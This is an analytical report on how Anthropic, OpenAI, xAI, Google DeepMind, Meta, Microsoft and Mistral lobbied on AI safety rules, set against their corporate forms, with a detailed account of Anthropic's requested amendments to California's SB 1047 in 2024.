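# AI Developers' Lobbying on Safety Regulation, Compared by Corporate Form

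## The developers, their legal forms and the rules in dispute

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have written rules, or tried to, on how these companies should manage the dangers of their models, and the companies have worked to shape those rules. Anthropic and OpenAI are mission-bound developers, which means each has a legal device, such as a special corporate status or a controlling nonprofit, that ties it to a stated public purpose. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral are conventional developers, which are ordinary companies, or parts of one, without such a device. Elon Musk's xAI started as a mission-bound developer and became a conventional one. The main question in this report is whether the mission-bound companies wanted different laws, or wanted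 much the same laws and spoke about them in a different tone. Answering it requires knowing which device bound each company, and from what date.

### The public benefit corporation

The most common legal device is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must weigh: stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific purpose in its charter. That purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

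Many ordinary companies profess good intentions. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force, as Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter to show Ortutay what the public benefit corporation is meant to change. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, refusing him would have breached their duties to shareholders, because his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. A public benefit charter is meant to give directors room to refuse such an offer. Directors largely decide how much to use that room, since the experts Ortutay consulted think Anthropic's arrangements leave the company wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

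### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a Delaware PBC, but they did not think the form was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. So in 2023 the company added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no share in the profits. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing and has no vote on general business but gives the Trust the right to elect and remove certain directors. Under the original design, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of those directors would grow gradually.

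Trust appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board only in 2026, when, as the company announced, Vas Narasimhan joined. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) finds from the final prospectus that the Trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of those four seats requires additional approval. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notice to a board committee, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. One of the five trustee positions was vacant when the company filed the prospectus.

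The trustees are separate from the board, although people move between the Trust and the company. Tino Cuéllar, who had co-led California's working group on frontier AI, became a trustee in January 2026 and then stepped down to take a job at the company, Anthropic announced. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the Trust the same year.

The founders in practice control the remaining three board seats. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on everything put to shareholders generally, including who fills those three seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust despite its board majority, and expects the founders to run the company until enough of them have left.

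Anthropic's ordinary shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC Partners. These seven buyers received Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote. Amazon (14.6 per cent of the company just after the listing) and Google (13.4 per cent) also hold Class N shares. Five of the seven buyers already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Zinner observes that supply contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but finds no sign that any supplier has used those rights to press the company. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test of the structure will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

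### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and has changed form twice. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit kept control. In May 2025 the company dropped a plan that would have ended this control. On 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it completed the change to its present structure. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the business beneath it became a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group.

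OpenAI's restructure also removed the profit caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that all the owners, including the Foundation, now hold regular stock that gains value in proportion. It also reports Mowshowitz's objection that fair compensation for what the nonprofit was giving up would have left it with more than half the shares.

The OpenAI Foundation got a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI Group, but its control comes from separate voting rights. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation alone appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, notes that the Foundation can also halt a model's release on safety grounds, but that it is not the only party with the right to dismiss directors.

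On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has more power than Anthropic's Trust, because it chooses the whole board of OpenAI Group, while the Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. But in October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the Group's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's safety committee and attends the Group's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI committed to have a second Foundation director leave the Group's board within a year.

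The Foundation is also a very rich charity. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the Foundation's first tax filing since the change valued its OpenAI holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced the Foundation's initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to technical work on reducing AI's risks.

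Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI Group in October 2025, and employees and other investors held 47 per cent. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment on a prior valuation of $730 billion, with $50 billion coming from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and NVIDIA. By simple division, the new investment amounts to about 13 per cent of the company, and every older stake shrank accordingly. OpenAI is not publicly listed. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026) reported that in September Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety and alignment. In November Greg Brockman, the company's president, pointed to a listing in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* (2026).

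### xAI and the conventional developers

Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, that state's version of the PBC. The form required an annual outside assessment of whether the company was meeting its commitment and a published report on its public impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI dropped the status in May 2024 without announcing it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts how the change became widely known only the next year, when CNBC reported on the state's records. In early 2026 xAI merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which listed on Nasdaq on 12 June. Musk kept control, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026).

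The other conventional developers have simpler histories. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes in Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through the same kind of shares. Microsoft gives each share one vote and has no controlling shareholder. Mistral, which three researchers founded in Paris in 2023, is still private. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025, with about 11 per cent.

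Founder control does not separate the two groups. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's share classes with theirs. The structures are clearly similar, but Anthropic adds the Trust. Investors do not separate the groups neatly either. Microsoft and Amazon have both invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls such stakes hedges against the big companies' own AI work and stresses that none of them gives control.

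In early December 2026 the main developers stood as follows.

| Developer | Mission device | Who elects the board | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC since 2021; Long-Term Benefit Trust since 2023 | The Trust elects four of seven directors; shareholders elect three, and the founders have 50.1% of that vote | Amazon 14.6% and Google 13.4%, both without general votes; public shareholders since November 2026 |
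| OpenAI | Nonprofit at the top since 2015; PBC since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | Foundation 26% and Microsoft about 27% in October 2025, less since; Amazon, SoftBank, NVIDIA |
| xAI, in SpaceX | None since May 2024; Nevada benefit corporation before that | SpaceX shareholders, under Musk's control | Musk; public shareholders since June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, in Alphabet | None | Alphabet shareholders; Page and Brin have most of the votes | Public shareholders |
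| Meta | None | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Zuckerberg; public shareholders |
| Microsoft | None | Shareholders, one vote per share | Public shareholders |
| Mistral | None | Shareholders | Founders, ASML, venture funds |

### The disputes

Six disputes supply nearly all the evidence on what these companies wanted.

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on safety duties and liability for large AI models.
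- May 2025 onward: the US House of Representatives voted for a ten-year halt to state AI laws, which the Senate struck out in July, and the argument over preemption (federal law overriding state law) has continued since.
- July 2025: the European Commission published the Code of Practice, a voluntary code by which makers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
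- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law, which Assemblymember Alex Bores co-authored.
- November 2026: Americans voted in elections in which two rival networks, Leading the Future (for light regulation and one national rulebook) and Public First (for stronger safeguards), had spent heavily.

The developers' legal forms changed during these disputes. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, OpenAI was still a capped-profit company under its nonprofit, and xAI had dropped its benefit status four months earlier, though most people did not know it. Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, a month before OpenAI became a PBC. Trust appointees were a minority on Anthropic's board in both years, so a comparison that applied the December 2026 forms throughout would wrongly treat them as a majority.

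### How a company takes a position

The most flexible method is a public letter to a bill's author, a committee or the governor, because the company decides how far to commit itself. It can praise the bill's aims and list its objections without saying clearly whether it wants the bill to pass.

A registered position, which is a stance formally filed with a legislature, leaves less room for vagueness. An organisation can file a position such as "support", "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended", and in California the committee staff's analysis of a bill lists the organisations on each side. A company that has filed "oppose unless amended" counts as an opponent until the bill's text changes, even if its letter is friendly. After the change, the old filing is a poor guide to the company's view of the new text.

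Companies also lobby through trade associations, which represent their member companies and often do not disclose which of them back a position. A company can stay silent about a bill, or praise it, while its dues help pay for the campaign against it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the company supported that campaign or argued against it in the association's meetings and lost.

A company that signs a document such as the Code of Practice accepts a text that somebody else wrote. Signatures are easy to compare because every company faces the same document at about the same time. They are weak evidence of motive, since a company may sign because it likes the rules or because signing is the easiest way to deal with a regulator.

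In the United States, large political donations go to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit on elections, and to 501(c)(4) groups, nonprofits that may do some political work and need not name their donors publicly. It can be difficult to tell whose position a donation represents. Anthropic is a disclosed donor to the nonprofit in the Public First network and gave the company's own money. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are among the main funders of Leading the Future, but they gave as individuals, and their donation is not legally OpenAI's.

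## Why legal form might, or might not, change lobbying

Two companies take different positions on a rule when one backs a bill that the other opposes, only one spends money to defeat it, or one accepts an obligation that the other refuses. If their words differ but their acts do not, they differ only in tone. A company can write warmly about AI safety and call for regulation in general, yet still ask a governor for a veto. Separating position from tone requires comparing companies on the same text at about the same date and asking whether each company's acts made the rule more likely to take effect, or stronger when it did, so even a grudging endorsement counts as support.

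Developers also give up more for some positions than for others. A developer that already publishes a safety framework gives up almost nothing by backing a law that requires one, so its support, though real, is poor evidence that it was acting on a mission. The evidence would be much better if a mission-bound developer backed a rule likely to hurt its business while conventional developers in the same line of business fought it.

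### What Delaware law requires of directors

The board of an ordinary American company has authority over lobbying, as it does over the rest of the business, and usually leaves it to the chief executive and a policy team. Stockholders do not normally get a binding vote on decisions such as sending a letter about a bill or giving money to a super PAC. Courts rarely second-guess such decisions, because they presume that informed directors with no personal stake acted properly (the "business judgment rule"). Federal law forbids companies from giving to federal candidates, but since the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision they may pay for independent campaigning.

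A PBC works the same way unless the PBC statute changes something. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* does not mention lobbying or political gifts. But it applies the directors' balancing duty to all the company's "business and affairs", which presumably include lobbying.

The balancing duty is easy to meet. A director satisfies it with a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If Anthropic's board opposed a strict safety bill because it would slow a careful developer and leave the field to careless ones, a court would very probably accept that decision. It would just as readily accept the opposite decision if the board reasoned that the bill would make everyone safer. Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. When directors have no conflict, a failure to balance does not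 count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise, so it is hard to win damages from them personally.

OpenAI Group's charter is stricter on safety and security questions, where its directors must consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general negotiated this provision in 2025. It is unclear whether it covers a letter about a safety bill.

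Few people can enforce the balancing duty. Directors do not owe it to the public, so someone harmed by an AI system could not use it to challenge the company's lobbying. Only stockholders who hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, alone or together, can sue. In a listed company, $2 million worth of stock is enough if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit far easier to bring, since a small fund with a strong interest in AI safety could now qualify. At the valuation of OpenAI's February 2026 investment round, 2 per cent of OpenAI was worth nearly $17 billion. Stockholders in either company would still have to show that the directors had failed the lenient test.

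The statute also requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the goals and measures, which may include lobbying but need not. The company has to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it.

The freedom that the PBC form gives directors to favour the mission adds less than it seems to, because an ordinary company's directors can also support a safety law if they can argue that it will benefit stockholders in the long run, for example by preventing an accident that would ruin the industry. The PBC form should matter most when directors can't make that argument and the position plainly sacrifices stockholders' interests, but such cases are likely to be rare.

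### What the Trust and the Foundation could do

A body that chooses directors can affect lobbying more than a legal duty that nobody enforces. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no direct say over lobbying, however, because its special stock carries no general vote. Trustees who disliked the company's stance on a bill could complain or replace directors, but the new directors would then have to persuade the rest of the board to instruct management. A board majority could also require its approval for every large political donation. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions, but given the limits on its stock, the Trust would presumably have to do so through the directors.

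The pseudonymous writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the agreement governing the Trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check what else the trustees may do. The same post shows that the Trust could easily lose its majority. In October 2026, before the listing, one of the Trust's four board seats was empty, which left three Trust-elected directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Trustees of that kind might object to a corrupt or reckless political gift but have no view on whether a safety bill is strict enough.

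The OpenAI Foundation could act faster through its power over OpenAI Group's whole board. But the two boards had almost the same members when the new structure began, so most of the directors who could have overruled the company's lobbying were also responsible for it. Federal tax law bars charities, including the Foundation, from taking part in election campaigns, but that bar does not normally extend to a separate taxable company that a charity controls.

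OpenAI's history is another reason for caution about how much formal powers matter. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Although the dispute was not about lobbying, a board that could not enforce its decision to dismiss the chief executive would probably have struggled to make the company take a position on a bill against his wishes.

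### Founders, staff and investors

Legal form and lobbying may go together because the same people chose both. Anthropic's founders, who picked the PBC form and the Trust, would presumably have lobbied much the same way from an ordinary company. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, quotes their filing as calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Ortutay reports that they have committed to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If leaders' beliefs explain lobbying, a company's positions should change when its leaders do, but not when only its legal form changes. A conventional company with a controlling founder, such as Meta, could then back strict rules as freely as any PBC if its founder wanted them.

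Outsiders learn about founders' beliefs mainly from what founders say, so any test of a company's position has to look beyond those statements. Even a founder's sincere belief in doing good doesn't rule out lobbying against a safety bill. Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley live in echo chambers where they really think their work is for humanity's good. Someone who believes that can honestly conclude that whatever helps the company, including the defeat of a bill, helps humanity.

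Even if no one goes to court, legal form could still affect lobbying through the people it attracts. A public mission may draw staff who care about safety and would protest or quit if the company fought every safety bill. It may also put off investors who want only profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock, and Ortutay reports that shareholders generally do not prefer the form, because it shifts power from them to the board.

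However, the most important investors have not chosen between companies by legal form. Amazon and Microsoft hold stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Training a frontier model costs so much that any company that wants to keep doing it must satisfy investors with tens of billions of dollars, who will ask about returns. Staff cannot be relied on to counter this pressure. They also own stock, and in the clearest test so far, at OpenAI in 2023, they used their power to support the chief executive against the nonprofit's board.

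### Commercial interest and the charge of capture

Economists have explained why a company might ask for regulation for reasons unrelated to any mission. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep newcomers out. In 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy, "raising rivals' costs", in which a company gains from a rule that raises its own costs because it raises its competitors' costs more. Both are forms of rent-seeking, which *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) defines as financial gain through political or legal manipulation at society's expense. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees.

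Vipra and Korinek (2023) applied this reasoning to AI in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so it burdens a large company less than a small one. They noted that the chief executives of Google and OpenAI were both asking for more regulation in 2023, and warned that such rules could cement the two companies' lead, whatever the intentions behind the requests. They also described Google and Microsoft pressing the EU to regulate the companies that build on general-purpose models instead of those that make them. The same commercial motive can therefore lead a company to ask for one rule and fight another, and it can operate in both conventional and mission-bound developers.

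The usual reply to the charge that safety rules hurt small firms is that the main AI safety bills exempt them. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups below those thresholds have little to comply with, so the simplest version of the charge is wrong.

A fixed compliance cost would still weigh more heavily on the smaller companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and the companies above it are the ones that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance cost every covered company $10 million a year. A developer just over the threshold would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on it. Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 according to Mowshowitz, would spend about 0.015 per cent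 of its revenue at that annual rate.

A different charge is that the large companies want weak rules and prefer to write them themselves. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, argues that Anthropic wants to keep control of regulation, and cites a *Politico* report that the company was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. A size threshold does not answer this charge, because a law can exempt every small firm and still require too little of the large ones.

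Anthropic's filing contains some evidence on both sides. Lansing quotes its warning that the rules it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors", which is the opposite of raising rivals' costs. But companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows little about what Anthropic expects. According to another passage Lansing quotes, regulators have used Anthropic's disclosures to scrutinise it more closely than less transparent competitors. This suggests a commercial reason for wanting regulation, since a company in that situation gains if the law makes its rivals disclose as much as it does.

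Mission and self-interest can also lead to the same request. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants most such measures to apply across the industry. A company that feared the technology would want a law binding everyone, and so would a company that feared losing customers if it alone were careful. The main weakness of the commercial explanation is that it can be made to fit almost any position after the fact. Testing it requires working out beforehand which rules would cost which company more. Vipra and Korinek themselves were not sure that the leading AI developers were maximising profit.

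### Business model

A developer's business model suggests which safety rules it has reason to oppose. Some developers, notably Meta and Mistral, have released models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. The developer then can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. A law that makes developers liable for later misuse therefore threatens an open-weight company much more than a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Vipra and Korinek mention a case in which researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to find attacks that also worked on ChatGPT and Claude. Such uses give open-weight developers reason to fear liability, and give their closed rivals reason to want them to bear it.

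Critics can also accuse closed developers of self-interest. Hazra and colleagues think that closed AI development resembles rent-seeking, because it monopolises innovation. Defenders of open weights can argue that a safety rule protects closed companies, and the rule's defenders can dismiss that argument as an excuse.

A company's customers also affect its lobbying. A company with hundreds of millions of consumer users has a lot to lose from rules on children's use of chatbots, while one that sells mainly to businesses may find that a legal safety standard reassures its buyers. Since OpenAI has a huge consumer product and Anthropic earns more of its money from businesses, the two could disagree about a bill for reasons unrelated to the Trust or the Foundation.

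Explaining lobbying by business model gives more specific predictions about each bill than the other explanations do, but the effects of business model are hard to separate from those of legal form. The companies most committed to open weights were conventional ones, so either factor could explain a split over liability between them and the mission-bound developers. Google is a useful comparison because it resembles OpenAI in business, with closed top models and enormous consumer products, but has a conventional corporate form. Business models also change, and a company may keep its models closed because it thinks open release is dangerous, in which case its beliefs explain both its business and its lobbying.

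### The government of the day

AI developers depend on governments for contracts, export permissions, power for data centres and approval of large deals, so they have reason to say what the people in office want to hear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and politicians have used the race with China as an argument against safety rules. In March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, both OpenAI, which was under a nonprofit, and Google, a conventional company, used that language in submissions to the federal government. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote of a global AI competition that policy decisions would settle. Abiri thinks the argument survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story, though companies may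 also believe it.

Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration have been much worse. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the disputes in the company's filing, including a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. Anthropic told investors that its views could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. It also said it expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

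That fits poorly with the idea that companies simply follow whoever is in power. Causation may also run the other way, if a company's positions damage its relations with the government. Companies also face different pressures from different governments. A developer can please a Republican White House by asking for one national rulebook while it cultivates the Democratic governors of California and New York. Relations with the government are therefore more likely to explain when a company changes its emphasis than what it originally wanted.

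### Telling the explanations apart

There are too few frontier developers to separate these explanations statistically, but some comparisons can help. OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025 under the same chief executive, and xAI dropped its benefit status in 2024 under the same owner. If either company's positions changed soon afterwards, legal form would be a plausible reason. If they stayed the same, founders' beliefs or commercial interest would look like stronger explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a mission device, so a gap between their positions would need another explanation, which could be the difference between a Trust and a Foundation, or their leaders or customers. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main one.

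| Explanation | PBC | Nonprofit-controlled company | Conventional company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Backs some rules that cost it money; changes if it gains or loses the form | The same, and more often if the nonprofit uses its power over the board | Backs only rules that it can justify as good for stockholders |
| Founders' beliefs | Follows its founders, before and after any change of form | Follows its top executives, whatever the nonprofit's formal powers | Follows its controlling founder, if it has one, even towards strict rules |
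| Staff and investors | Backs stricter rules while safety-minded staff have influence; softens as outside money grows | Much the same, with more softening after each large investment | Stays close to what investors want |
| Commercial interest | Backs rules that it already meets or that cost rivals more; opposes the others | The same | The same |
| Business model | Accepts testing and disclosure if it sells closed models to businesses | Accepts the same rules if its models are closed; resists rules on consumer products | Opposes liability for misuse if it releases open weights; otherwise acts like a mission-bound company with the same products |
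| Government of the day | Moves towards the administration when it needs something from it | The same | The same |

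## Letters and formal positions on California's SB 1047 in 2024

SB 1047 is the earliest good basis for comparing the developers, because most of them wrote to lawmakers about it within two months in the summer of 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. The companies sent most of their letters while the bill was in the Assembly, where its text kept changing, so the date of each letter matters.

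### What the bill required

The bill applied only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the threshold for operations was roughly ten times the computation used to train any existing model. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) at a large enough scale would also count as a developer.

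Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for and prevent "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from crimes a model committed on its own, or something comparably grave. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a company that released open weights would not have had to shut down copies others had downloaded. Cloud companies had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

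The June version would have created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to accredit outside auditors. From 2028, developers would have needed an auditor's certificate to release a covered model. Even if a violation harmed nobody, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones.

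OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had voluntary frameworks much like the protocol. Senator Wiener's office presented the bill as writing into law commitments that the largest companies had already made. For these three companies, the main change was that the bill would let the state enforce the commitments and let courts judge the companies by how well they had kept them.

### Anthropic's requested amendments

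In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) took the position "support if amended". The company said it did not support the bill as written and promised support only if the committee made every change it asked for. If the committee made only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support the result.

Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was less than a year old, and its staff had found many ambiguities in it when they first applied it to a product launch. State officials might therefore prescribe the wrong practices. Anthropic wanted companies to write and publish their own protocols, and to be liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, even if somebody else had misused the model. It agreed that a court should not blame a laptop's manufacturer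 for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, but argued that AI developers have a duty to try to train their models to refuse such work, because such training is possible.

Wiener and the committee amended the bill in mid-August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the version that both houses passed at the end of the month, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024).

| Anthropic's request | Its reason | The final bill |
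|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, act only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Safety practice was too new to prescribe | Largely adopted: most fines required harm or imminent danger, but the attorney general could seek court orders earlier |
| Consider the protocol's quality when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Gives companies a reason to write protocols that work | Adopted |
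| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Vague, wide powers and no experience of building frontier models | Adopted, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Follows from abolishing the Division | Adopted, with a copy for the attorney general |
| Remove criminal penalties and mentions of perjury | Not essential to the bill's aims | Adopted |
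| Drop the rule on uniform public prices for models and computing power | Unrelated to catastrophic risk | Adopted |
| Lock up a dangerous model's weights instead of deleting them | Deletion could destroy a very costly asset | Partly adopted: the bill no longer named deletion as a remedy |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Duplicated federal requirements | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | A 72-hour deadline would distract people handling the incident | Not adopted |
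| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the company's protocol, and leave out contractors | Broad wording could encourage leaks and disruption | Not adopted |
| Remove the open-ended category of other grave harms | Too vague | Not adopted |

The August changes also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty to take "reasonable care", according to the bill campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The new wording was less demanding. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that ordinary negligence law already required everyone to take reasonable care, so the bill mostly spelled out what that duty meant for AI developers.

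### Three of the requests in detail

The change to penalties weakened the bill most. Suppose a developer spent $200 million on computing power to train a model, then released it without running a biological-weapons test that its own protocol required, causing no harm or imminent danger. Under the version that Anthropic criticised in July, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of $20 million or more. Under the final bill, they could have asked a court to order the test but could not have sought that penalty.

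The final bill was softer on enforcement before harm than Anthropic's proposal, which would have kept it for a company that failed to write, publish or follow a protocol. If an untested model had later helped cause a disaster, its developer would have faced the $20 million penalty, but that is small compared with the damages for a harm of $500 million or more. Victims could already sue for those damages under ordinary law. The amendment therefore weakened the part of the bill that lawsuits could not replace, the threat of a large fine for carelessness that had not yet hurt anyone.

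The final bill dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, but it gave California's Government Operations Agency the power to write binding rules for audits and voluntary guidance for developers, under a nine-member board. Developers would no longer have needed an auditor's certificate before a release, so an auditor could not have blocked one. But annual audits would have begun in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version, and developers would have had to publish redacted audit reports.

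Anthropic proposed that the bill's new whistleblower protections cover an employee who reported that the company was breaking its protocol, but not one who thought the protocol itself was too weak. The final bill rejected that limit and protected staff and contractors who reported a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law. Anthropic's version would have left a serious gap, since the company would write the protocol and its staff would be best placed to see that it was inadequate. The other large companies were less open on this subject. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that the long letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google contained little about it.

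### Did Anthropic rescue the bill or weaken it?

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog gave the less generous reading. Its *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported that bills including SB 1047 had come out of the committee "with a little less teeth", and the penalty example supports that reading.

Anthropic defended the changes by arguing that provisions with little bearing on catastrophic risk had caused much of the opposition, and that removing them would widen support. There is little evidence that support widened. The Assembly passed the amended bill 49 to 15, but the Senate then approved it 29 to 9, a smaller majority than in May. OpenAI announced its opposition six days after the amendments, and neither Google nor Meta is known to have dropped its objections. However, the bill's opponents had also had the whole summer to organise, and a stricter version might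 have done worse.

Some of Anthropic's requests suited its business. The pricing rule would have limited how it sold access to its models, and the checks on cloud customers would have fallen on Amazon and Google, which had both invested in it. The liability request is harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic asked the state to make developers share responsibility for some of the harm that other people did with their models, and no other developer is known to have asked for that. Under the final bill, courts would have compared a developer's protocol with its competitors', and Anthropic may have expected to do well in the comparison. Even so, it was offering to accept a legal risk that the other companies were trying to avoid.

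### Was Anthropic's final letter support?

On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was substantially improved, "to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). The company valued the duty to have a safety protocol and be honest about it, the clearer liability, and the pressure on companies to invest in safety research. It still worried that the state might misuse the audits and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, but thought the burdens would be manageable if officials were judicious.

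Observers have disagreed about whether Anthropic supported the bill. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) treated its position as support, as did much of the press. Others count Anthropic as neutral, and scorecards of company lobbying are divided in the same way. The argument for neutrality is that a company can think a bill slightly better than nothing and still prefer that the governor wait for a better one. Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. He wrote about what should happen "if" it became law, and offered principles for future rules whether or not it did.

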